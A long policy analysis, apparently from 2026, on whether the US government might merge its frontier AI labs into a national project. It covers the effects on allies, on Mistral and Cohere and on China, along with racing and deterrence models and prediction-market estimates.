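The American project might also exclude DeepMind's London staff while keeping their work. An order like the one Anthropic received in June would stop most of them from using their own models. They could move to the United States, but they would need visas and probably security clearance, which the government normally gives only to citizens. It could make exceptions, as it did for British scientists at Los Alamos. Security officials would surely point out that one of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Butcher also reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, warned that AI companies cannot yet stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

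Some staff might start or join a European lab rather than move. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, used to work at DeepMind. But English courts will enforce reasonable agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, whereas California's mostly won't. DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff to stay out of the industry for up to a year. The British government could strengthen its position by banning such agreements before a merger.

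Even then, a team that left would have to do without Google's chips. The comparison with 1952 is weakest here. Britain's first bomb used much the same approach as the American one of 1945 and was still a powerful weapon, but an AI model seven years behind the best would be almost useless as a competitor.

Licensed access is the most likely consolation for Britain. According to Butcher, the October reversal restored the British agency AISI's access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI had apparently needed Washington's consent to test even the models of Google DeepMind, which is also based in London.

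### Mistral and Cohere

Mistral, in France, and Cohere, in Canada, are independent companies, so Washington cannot put pressure on them through a parent company, but it could still limit their access to chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have left France and Canada free to buy advanced AI chips but capped sales to many other countries, including Poland, a NATO ally. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. A future rule could easily exempt a different set of countries.

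Cloud contracts are a second weakness. In December 2024 Canada promised Cohere up to C$240 million to help it buy computing power from a new Canadian data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company. Canada has legal authority over the building, but CoreWeave must also obey American law.

An American project probably wouldn't need to buy either company, since it could hire the people it wanted. If it tried to buy one, the home government could object. France screens foreign investment in AI, and in 2020 it stopped an American company, Teledyne, from buying Photonis, a French maker of night-vision components. ASML could also help Mistral resist a purchase. It invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025 and became its largest shareholder, with about 11%.

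Being shut out of American models might even help these companies, provided they could still get chips. European and Canadian customers who could not buy the project's best model, or feared losing access to it, would have more reason to buy a local one.

Cohere is already selling to such customers. On 24 April 2026 it announced that it would combine with Aleph Alpha, a German start-up. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* values the combined company at about $20 billion and reports that the Canadian and German governments supported the deal. The Schwarz Group, a German retailer, would invest $600 million and provide cloud infrastructure. Fortune (2026) presents the deal as part of a wider attempt by "middle powers" to offer alternatives to American and Chinese AI.

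The deal was a modest merger of AI developers. Aleph Alpha had stopped building foundation models in mid-2024, so the deal did not remove a competing model developer. Aleph Alpha's shareholders were to receive only 10% of the combined company, according to The Logic. The $600 million would cover only about four days of OpenAI's 2026 spending on computing power. The two companies mainly offered governments and regulated industries control over their own data, which does not require a frontier model.

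### Public projects and a rival coalition

National projects are harder to absorb because governments fund them and can refuse to hand them over. If the US banned further chip exports, the chips already in their data centres would keep working. But the projects would soon fall behind without new chips, and their governments might settle for a licence to use American models.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone, build frontier models together. It argues that imported models can be withdrawn, that governments may stop companies from publishing the best open models, and that separate national champions would duplicate each other's infrastructure and remain behind. The partnership would have a few core research sites,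 and its members would share costs and licences.

The allied countries have far less AI computing power than the United States. In October 2025 the known AI computing clusters of the other G7 countries had the computing power of about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 for American clusters. The EU hopes to narrow the gap with five "gigafactories" of at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If those chips were as powerful as Nvidia's Rubin processors, the five sites would equal at least 2.5 million H100s, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. This comparison favours the EU, because many users would share the European sites and OpenAI will have grown a lot by 2027.

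The proposal is more convincing on funding. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, which several rich countries could afford together. But a lab also has to pay for failed experiments and several projects at once, and OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 alone is $50 billion.

They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The figure overstates the available talent because it includes people who have settled in America and may not want to leave.

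The most serious problem is that the partnership would need American-designed chips, as its supporters acknowledge. A US government running a single project would have a strong motive to keep those chips for itself. The partnership would therefore have to buy most of its hardware before such a project began, or find a way to make the US keep selling.

### ASML and other essential suppliers

Allied countries have some bargaining power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists threats they could make, including refusing to supply chipmaking equipment, supplying China instead, barring their citizens from working on American AI projects and closing their markets to American AI.

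ASML is the best-known example of an ally's leverage over American labs, because no other company makes extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines. The Dutch government already controls their export. However, most American AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so the Netherlands would have to cut off Taiwan to hurt the American labs. TSMC could keep using the machines it already has, so a refusal to service them would cause trouble much sooner than a refusal to sell new ones. Washington could retaliate, since ASML makes the machines' light source, an essential part, in San Diego.

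South Korea could do damage faster by withholding the high-bandwidth memory that leading AI processors need. The American company Micron makes it too, but probably not enough to replace both SK hynix and Samsung. But South Korea depends on American troops for its defence, so a threat to do this would be hard to believe in ordinary times.

Forethought accepts that many of these threats look unlikely today but expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that they may lose all influence over it. That is plausible, but the suppliers would still do better to bargain early, because a project that already has enough chips needs them less.

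### What designers of a US project offer allies

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes that an alliance of democracies develop superintelligence together. He would include Britain for DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and NATO members for their industry. His model is the 1943 Quebec Agreement, under which the United States and Britain shared nuclear research, but he does not discuss how Congress ended that sharing in 1946. He also wants the largest data centres to be in the United States, which would leave the allies as dependent as Britain was in 1946. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that no such coalition had formed by May 2026.

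AGI Corp, the widely owned company that Bostrom proposes, might reserve shares with extra votes for people from countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. A foreign government could also regulate the company's products at home, sue it in American courts if it neglected a public mission in its charter, and, as a last resort, seize any data centres on its territory.

Buying influence this way would be expensive. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in September, 1% of the company would cost $14 billion. The US government can also block foreign investments on security grounds, and Bostrom acknowledges that it might stop the company from selling its best systems abroad. An allied country could then receive dividends as a shareholder but be unable to use those systems.

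A third model is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept it above half. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. On matters such as budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

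Intelsat's terms became fairer over time. The European countries had considered a rival system but lacked the technology, so they accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate. New agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of the vote at 40%. Intelsat also worked, reaching global coverage five years after it was founded.

Forethought adapts this to AGI in its 2026 proposal. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Releasing model weights, deploying models and choosing their basic goals would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

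The voting rule may protect allies less than it seems to. The United States would own 52% of the project, the other founders 15% and countries in good standing 10%, which leaves 23% for later investors. Companies could buy these remaining shares but not vote them. If companies bought all 23% and only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%. It would then pass the two-thirds mark by itself, though it would still need the agreement of five other founders.

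The physical safeguards are stronger. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, the leaders of any founding country could shut down every data centre, and each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model weights. These measures address the problem Britain faced in 1946, when the McMahon Act cut off its access to American nuclear research. Congress could still abandon the agreement, but the other founders could then stop the project from running.

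Washington's reasons for agreeing are less clear. In the 1960s it wanted goodwill from developing countries in its competition with the Soviet Union, and it offered to share the satellite system before its allies had seriously pressed it to. It depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites, which gives it some reason to share again. But an administration that withheld models from British testers because the companies were American seems unlikely to give nine governments an off switch, unless it believed it could not get enough chips or researchers any other way.

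Allies that joined would also lose their own frontier labs, since members would have to ban frontier training outside the project. Canada would be a founder, so Cohere would have to give up on reaching the frontier. France is not among the founders. If it stayed out to protect Mistral's chance of reaching the frontier, it could lose its good standing and therefore its right to trade in AI with members.

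## Whether merging domestic labs would reduce the number of global poles

Merging the American labs would immediately reduce the number of frontier AI companies in the world. Its effect on the number of countries with frontier AI would depend on what the merged lab and its rivals did next.

Suppose that five American labs hold 20, 20, 15, 15 and 10% of the world's frontier compute, and four Chinese labs hold 6, 5, 5 and 4%. (China's actual share of AI compute is much smaller than 20%.) A simple count gives nine labs, but it treats a lab with 4% the same as one with 20%. Economists often prefer the effective number of actors, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Nine equal labs would have an effective number of nine, and the number falls as the shares become less equal.

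Here the squared shares add up to 0.145, so the effective number is about 6.9. If the five American labs merge, one lab has 80%, the squared shares add up to 0.65, and the effective number drops to 1.5. Counted by state, with 80% for the United States and 20% for China, the effective number is 1.5 both before and after the merger.

The merger therefore removes most of the independent companies at once but leaves the number of states unchanged. A partial merger would reduce the number of companies much less. If it left two American labs with 40% each, the effective number would be 3.0, twice the number after a full merger.

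China would stop being a pole only if the American lead became so large that the US government could decide what China did with advanced AI. Writers on the subject call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

### How much faster a merged lab would be

The merged lab would have four times the compute of its largest member, but it would be four times as fast only if research speeds up in proportion to compute, which may not be the case. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that the pace of research is proportional to compute raised to the power of 1/2 (the elasticity), so four times the compute would double the pace.

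Gan applies this to a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each lab's compute doubles every six months whatever it does. If a lab has m times the usual compute, his formula for the length of the period, T months, becomes:

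2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^1.5 − 1)/√m

With m = 4 the period lasts 11.2 months. It doesn't fall all the way to nine months because the faster lab reaches each stage earlier, when its data centres have grown less. The table applies the same method to other elasticities and to two things that could go wrong.

| Months needed (18 without a merger) | Elasticity 1/4 | Elasticity 1/2 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
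| Merger with no losses | 13.6 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Research stops for six months during integration | 17.8 | 14.6 | 11.4 |
| The lab halves the share of compute it spends on research | 15.7 | 14.4 | 13.0 |
| Both | 19.6 | 17.2 | 14.8 |

At Gan's elasticity, either problem removes about half of the gain, and the two together remove nearly all of it. At an elasticity of 1/4, they make merging slower than not merging. A complete halt is a harsh assumption, since the labs could keep their old projects running while engineers combined the code and the chips. But six months is not long for that job, given that ICL needed more than a decade to combine its computer ranges.

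The loss of domestic rivalry could matter much more than the table suggests. In Gan's model, three racing labs finish in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. By his formula, labs under that rule would use less than 0.1% of their compute to make models more capable. A merged lab that still feared China would presumably slow down much less.

Nobody has measured the elasticity well, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the apparent improvement in algorithms may come from compute growth, which suggests high returns. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that halving compute growth would slow the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete by about 45 to 50%. That is close to proportional, but it is a relationship between growth rates. If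 the estimate is right, pooling would therefore give the merged lab a one-time jump, worth about a year of compute growth at Gan's rate, but would not lastingly speed up its progress.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a reason for lower returns. Researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best models, which take more compute as the models grow. A merged lab that quadrupled both its research compute and its largest training run could conduct no more of these experiments than before. Better data would help, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) recommends that labs publish their staff numbers by seniority and their spending on experimental compute over time.

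### When a lead becomes decisive

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of the next one. If the leading country stopped, the second would take about a year to catch up. A merger without losses would add about seven months, giving the United States a lead of roughly 11 to 15 months. With a six-month halt, the lead would be closer to 7 to 11 months.

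The value of a lead that size depends on how fast AI is improving. In Gan's scenario, a lab takes about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and three more to reach the top. A rival three months behind would be only halfway up when the leader reached the top.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) rely on this kind of acceleration in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* to answer critics who had pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. They reply that a country whose AI systems did all of its AI research could turn those months into an overwhelming advantage.

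Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning the race to AGI would be so decisive. Each new generation of AI may bring only a moderate advantage over the one before, so a country might have to be 15 generations ahead, rather than one, for its lead to be decisive. Rivals can narrow the gap by stealing model weights or by training their own systems on the outputs of the leader's models. Military strength depends on producing weapons in large numbers, and robotics is improving more slowly than software. And if AI research accelerated so sharply that people lost control of the systems, no country would hold the advantage.

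The merger would change the number of global poles only if the country's lead were decisive with pooled compute but not without it. This is a fairly narrow set of cases, and nobody can say how likely it is. If progress stays gradual, adding seven months to the lead is unlikely to be decisive, and if progress becomes explosive, the existing lead might be enough without a merger.

Merging domestic labs might matter more for who holds the advantage than for the number of poles. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government can monitor it and take it over, whereas a government project faces no such check at home. Other countries could still pressure a government project to share its model weights by threatening war or refusing to supply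 parts for chipmaking.

### A race with fewer teams

A second argument for merging concerns safety. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives a well-known mathematical version of it, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

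Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the probability of disaster with n teams is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. A team that cuts its precautions improves its chance of winning, but it adds to the danger only if it wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less reason to be careful.

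In the table, µ is 1, so a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as by going from the lowest skill to the highest. Nine teams represent the companies in the hypothetical example, five represent those left after an American merger, and two represent those left if China merges its labs as well.

| Probability of disaster | Nine teams | Five teams | Two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities unknown, enmity 1 | 89% | 80% | 50% |
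| Capabilities unknown, enmity 0.5 | 78% | 60% | 0% |
| All capabilities known, enmity 1 | 90% | 83% | 67% |
| All capabilities known, enmity 0.5 | 80% | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and the table mostly supports this. The exception is a version where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Extra teams can make that race safer, because the winner takes risks only if every team turned out weak. But two hostile teams are still very dangerous. In the first two rows, the number of teams matters only when multiplied by their enmity, so a merger that cut four teams to two and doubled their enmity would not reduce the danger. Going from several American companies to one American and one Chinese national project could easily double the enmity, since the remaining rivals would be governments.

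These probabilities are not forecasts. The model also gives every team the same chance of being strong, which doesn't fit a merged lab with 80% of the compute. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of one. A large enough lead lets the winner take every precaution, which is probably the best theoretical support for a merger.

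Whether the leader could use that freedom is less certain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to two states that either pause or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, and allows catastrophe to be worse than losing. Nearly equal states tend to race unless they greatly fear catastrophe. When the gap is wider, the leader may find it best to pause while the state behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. An American merger might give the United States time to pause but leave China with a good reason to keep racing.

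### Merging in turn, theft and sabotage

China could respond most directly by merging its own labs. CRRC's size was enough to prompt the plan to combine Siemens' and Alstom's train businesses, and a merged American lab would be far more alarming. In the invented example, the largest American lab starts with 3.3 times the compute of the largest Chinese one. The American merger raises this to 13 times, and a Chinese merger lowers it to 4 times. At an elasticity of 1/2, the American lab's speed advantage rises from 1.8 times to 3.7 times, then falls to 2.0 times.

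If the United States and China each merged their labs, the two mergers would cancel most of either country's gain relative to the other and leave two frontier companies instead of nine. The Chinese government might struggle to make its companies pool their chips, so its merger could be slower or less complete than the American one.

Stealing the American model would be cheaper for China than building its own. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions behind racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this. On these assumptions, China keeps up with the American project if its spying works, and has a reason to attack before the project finishes if it doesn't.

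They see three ways out, each with a problem. China might not understand the stakes, but then the United States has no need to race. The United States might hide its progress, but huge data centres are hard to hide. China might expect to win, but only if the race is so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security would centralise the project and expose it to a single military attack. A merger that changed only who gave the orders would be less exposed, because the data centres could stay where they are. Spies would still benefit from finding all the best methods in one organisation.

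An attack seems much less likely than theft. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suspect that many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They are less confident about what would happen if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

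Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, regard an American Manhattan Project for AI as a bid for monopoly, and they also expect rivals to resist it. To make such resistance orderly, they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power knows that the others will disable any project that comes close to dominance. The means range from covert sabotage to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. If this worked, no state could win decisively, and there would still be two poles, counting by state, however many labs each state had merged.

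Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a determined state towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection.

David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries that AI could improve itself within days or weeks, before rivals had time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the process at months or years. No one can settle this disagreement before the self-improvement happens, which is a serious weakness in a plan that depends on timing.

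Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could give states more time but would not last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually make giant data centres unnecessary, and smaller sites would be harder to find and bomb. A well-protected project might also withstand cyberattacks, leaving its rivals with only missile strikes. A merged lab with government security would probably become that secure sooner than five separate companies would.

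### Restraint and the case for racing

Katzke and Futerman would prefer that the two powers agree not to build superintelligence. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will too, so even very imperfect inspections could provide enough assurance.

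The result depends heavily on the value assigned to mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use more cautious payoffs: 3 for each side if both hold back, 3 for a lone racer, 1 each if both race, and 0 for a side that holds back alone. They conclude that racing no longer dominates, but it still weakly dominates, because it is as good as holding back if the other side holds back and better if the other side races. Their case rests more on the claims that cooperation brings extra benefits and that a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

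Supporters of racing mostly reject that last claim. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, cites the Alibaba chief executive's plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. It argues that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Aschenbrenner, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, adds a safety argument that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the leader can use part of its lead to make AI safe and then negotiate from strength.

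Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner assumes a government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the US government does. They also find that China is not obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public. This strengthens the objection to the 2024 proposal, which is that a declared American race could start a Chinese one.

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they will build it. They should hold back if an agreement with inspections could reduce the chance of China building it to below 10%.

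A merger could make inspections easier, since there would be fewer organisations to check. But it would also make China's leaders more suspicious, and they would have to agree to the inspections too. China seems most likely to respond with imitation and theft, both of which would tend to keep it in the contest.

### Open-weight models and new labs

Researchers who disliked the merged lab might leave and start new companies, replacing some of those the merger removed. If one such company obtained 2% of the world's frontier compute and the merged lab kept 78%, the number of companies would rise from five to six, but the effective number would rise only from 1.5 to 1.6.

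The new lab would have one thirty-ninth of the merged lab's compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If the new lab's own compute also quadrupled every year, as in Gan's scenario, it could match the merged lab's current abilities in about a year and a half. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms improve more slowly at small scale, by 1.5 times a year, in which case catching up would take about two years. Either lag would still leave the new lab a serious competitor in an ordinary industry, but in Gan's scenario the takeoff period would be over by then.

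Former employees know things that a thief might miss, such as which experiments failed. A government that wanted to keep the merger intact would probably try to limit departures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the movement of staff between labs and countries, and the many open-weight models, as evidence that no full race is under way yet.

Open-weight models let more people use AI, but they are less likely to create new poles, because building the next model still takes researchers and a great many chips. The best Chinese open models also trail the best American models, and they might fall further behind if the American labs merged.

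Publication could nevertheless make a decisive lead harder to gain. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and a government that had merged its labs to beat China would be unlikely to publish much. But it could not stop Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek from publishing, so a new lab in Paris or Seoul would still have strong models to start from.

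## What the cases share and how likely a merger is

These effects matter only if a merger happens. Governments have put competing producers under one command before, but rarely when the companies could manage without the state.

| Case | Trigger | Instrument | Who resisted | Did the number of separate producers fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AGI programme, proposed 2024 | Fear of a Chinese lead | Contracts, priority orders | Congress did not act | No |
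| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | A refused contract term | Threats, then a supply chain designation | Anthropic, in court | No |
| US government shares in labs, 2026 | Wish to share AI profits | Donated shares | Labs other than OpenAI showed no interest | No |
| China's national AI team, from 2017 | Plan to lead in AI by 2030 | Titles, data, test sites | Nobody; companies applied | No |
| Chinese state investment, since 2025 | Labs' need for money | Minority shares | Founders who kept the votes | No |
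| Hygon and Sugon, 2025 | Official encouragement of mergers | Share exchange | Nobody openly; share prices moved | No |
| South Korea's AI contest, since 2025 | Dependence on foreign models | Chips, data, elimination | Naver, over its removal | No |
| Noetra in Japan, 2026 | American and Chinese spending | Subsidy | Nobody prominent | Unclear |
| British and American atomic work, 1943 | War | Agreement between leaders | American officials wary of sharing | Yes, until 1947 |
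| US railways, 1917 | War | An act of Congress | Nobody successfully | Yes, until 1920 |
| ICL, 1968 | IBM's dominance | Grant and share purchase | Hardly anyone | Yes, two to one |
| Hynix, 1999 | Debt after a financial crisis | Threat of financial sanctions | LG | Yes, three to two |
| CRRC, 2015 | Underbidding abroad | State ownership | Nobody able to stop it | Yes, two to one |
| Siemens and Alstom, 2019 | CRRC's size | Political support | European Commission | No |

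The number of separate organizations fell in five of the fourteen cases, none of which involved AI. In 1943 and 2015, governments combined organizations they already owned. Woodrow Wilson acted during a war and under a law that gave him the power. One of the two British computer makers wanted to leave the business, and the South Korean conglomerates needed credit. LG comes closest to being a private company that a government merged against its will in peacetime, though it got a much better price by holding out.

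Ownership and money don't always determine whether a merger happens. Sugon's deal with Hygon was not completed despite a state-backed shareholder, and the European Commission blocked the Siemens-Alstom merger despite its political support. Noetra is a different kind of exception, since 44 companies, many of them rich, joined it without any visible pressure. They gave up very little, because they kept their own businesses and got a large subsidy.

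American labs need the state much less. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, well under 1% of what the company was earning a year by May 2026. The government's power over such a company is mostly the power to harm it, as the threat to Anthropic's cloud contracts showed. A government can probably reduce the number of rich companies more easily by cutting one off than by merging two.

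China is somewhere in between. The state owns little of the leading labs but could make it impossible for any of them to operate. So far, it has mostly used that power to block deals.

### Two forecasts from 2024

Two forecasts made in 2024 disagree about where American policy is heading. In one of them, Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects the leading labs to merge into a government project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks people in Washington will become frightened around 2026 or 2027 and ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.

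Convergence Analysis, a research group, expected the government to gain control step by step as its security worries grew. It listed thirteen groups of measures, including inspections, seats on company boards, approval of large training runs and limits on customers. It thought consolidating the labs was unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons, because officials could get most of what they wanted from these measures with far fewer drawbacks. It also thought officials would fear damaging an American lead that they credited to private competition. The group saw full nationalisation as a last resort.

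The first part of Aschenbrenner's forecast has been fairly accurate. By the end of 2024 a congressional commission had recommended a crash programme to build AGI, and by mid-2026 the president, a socialist senator and the head of OpenAI were all discussing public stakes in AI companies. Most of this debate, though, is about who should own or control the companies, and much less is about a crash programme. The debate may also be a poor guide to what comes next, since the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control.

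The rest of the forecast has not come true. The Genesis Mission does not aim at AGI, no labs have merged into a government project, and the White House task force must protect competition under its charter. The forecast period runs to the end of 2028, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. But a merger on Aschenbrenner's schedule would now require a sharp change of policy within two years.

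Events so far fit the Convergence forecast better. In June 2026 an order made Anthropic switch off two models, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) concludes that Washington can suspend a developer's flagship product with little warning. OpenAI also made concessions in talks with officials that summer, according to Altman's account in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and the planned system for reporting security incidents also fit this forecast better.

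The Convergence forecast was also much easier to get right. It covered thirteen groups of measures, so almost anything the government did to a lab would count in its favour, and it gave no dates or probabilities. Control in 2026 tended to change suddenly, with some measures partly or fully undone, rather than tighten gradually. The government partly lifted the June order within two weeks, a court blocked one of the two designations of Anthropic, and the White House reversed its restriction on British testing.

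### What surveys and prediction markets ask

The most careful estimate comes from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), which reports on a three-hour workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Participants assumed that an AI able to speed up AI research tenfold would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035, and estimated the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire it. A project counted only if the government decided when training started and stopped, and received the finished model.

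The average answer was 34%, with an average uncertainty range of 11% to 61%. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. The participants divided the total among five forms of project:

| Form of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government-led consortium of two or more labs | 14% |
| Contract with one private lab | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalisation of a lab partway through the work | 4% |
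| Legal compulsion of one lab | 3% |

Only the first form could include a merger, and it also covers labs that work together but stay separate. The probability that a merged lab builds the first such system must therefore be below 14%, perhaps well below. Four participants thought officials would favour a consortium to avoid choosing one lab over the others, while two doubted that such fierce rivals could work together well. One participant mentioned OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

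The workshop's historical data gave a higher figure. Its organisers sorted 35 earlier American technologies into five categories and found that the government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the important AI developments. The average across the five categories, weighted equally, is 59%. The AI category seems the most relevant to an industry that already has private money and customers, and the participants' estimate was closer to that category's 23%. None of the 35 cases involved nationalisation.

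Prediction markets mostly cover government control or ownership of AI companies rather than mergers. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company or project before 2029?* (2025) would resolve to yes even if the state took over only one small firm. A similar question on the betting site Kalshi would too. It stood at 37% on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026), and at 40% in June, according to Octagon AI (2026). CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* republishes a question about ownership from the play-money site Manifold. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has separate answers for "soft" and "hard" nationalisation.

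Other forecasting questions are about a national project. Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* is about whether Aschenbrenner's forecast will come true, including the researchers' move to a secure site. Metaculus has *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* and a question on whether the group that develops the first AGI will belong to a government project. Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* counts a forced merger, but also any public investment of $10 billion or more in a single AI project.

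Only Manifold's *Will the USG centralize frontier AI development in a single government project?* requires that no private American competitor remain. This would have to happen before the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 25%.

| Question | Estimate | Participants | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: single US project, no private American rivals | 57% | 4 | December 2025 |
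| Manifold: public AI "Manhattan Project" in the US or China by 2030 | 77% | 7 | Undated |
| Manifold: US "Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029 | 35% | 42 | January 2025 |
| Metaculus: launch of a Manhattan or Apollo project for AGI | Median of May 2028 | 71 | December 2024 |
| Metaculus: developer of the first AGI is part of a government project | 11% | 94 | October 2025 |
| Metaculus: US control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | 20% | 82 | November 2025 |
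| Octagon AI, on Kalshi: US operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | 40% | 419 contracts traded | June 2026 |
| CoinRithm, from Manifold: top US lab nationalised by 2030 | 65% | 39 | June 2026 |
| Manifold: "hard" nationalisation of any frontier company by 2030 | 47% | 9 | September 2025 |

These estimates are inconsistent. Nationalising a top lab would nearly always give the government operational control of it, yet in June 2026 one market gave nationalisation a 65% chance and another gave government control of any AI company a 40% chance. The highest figures come from small groups betting play money. The two questions with the most participants have the lowest estimates, 11% and 20%.

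Prediction markets on this subject also overreact to news. The odds of a government stake in OpenAI rose from 18% to 64% in three days in June 2026, according to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* (2026). By July, a market listed in Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in?* put the odds of a US government stake by the end of the year at 16% for OpenAI and 20% for Anthropic.

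None of the nine questions is specifically about a merger. Even the strictest could resolve to yes without one, if the government banned private training or took all the chips. The 57% also comes from only four people, so it deserves almost no weight.

### How the labs see the prospect

Sam Altman took questions on the social network X on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* and Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* report that he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not look "super likely on the current trajectory". He said he wanted a close partnership between governments and AI companies instead, and that he sensed a fear of nationalisation behind many of the questions.

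His company was less accommodating about its own models. Someone asked whether OpenAI's contracts would require it to give the Defense Department an AGI if it built one. Katherine Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said no, adding that the company controls which models it deploys.

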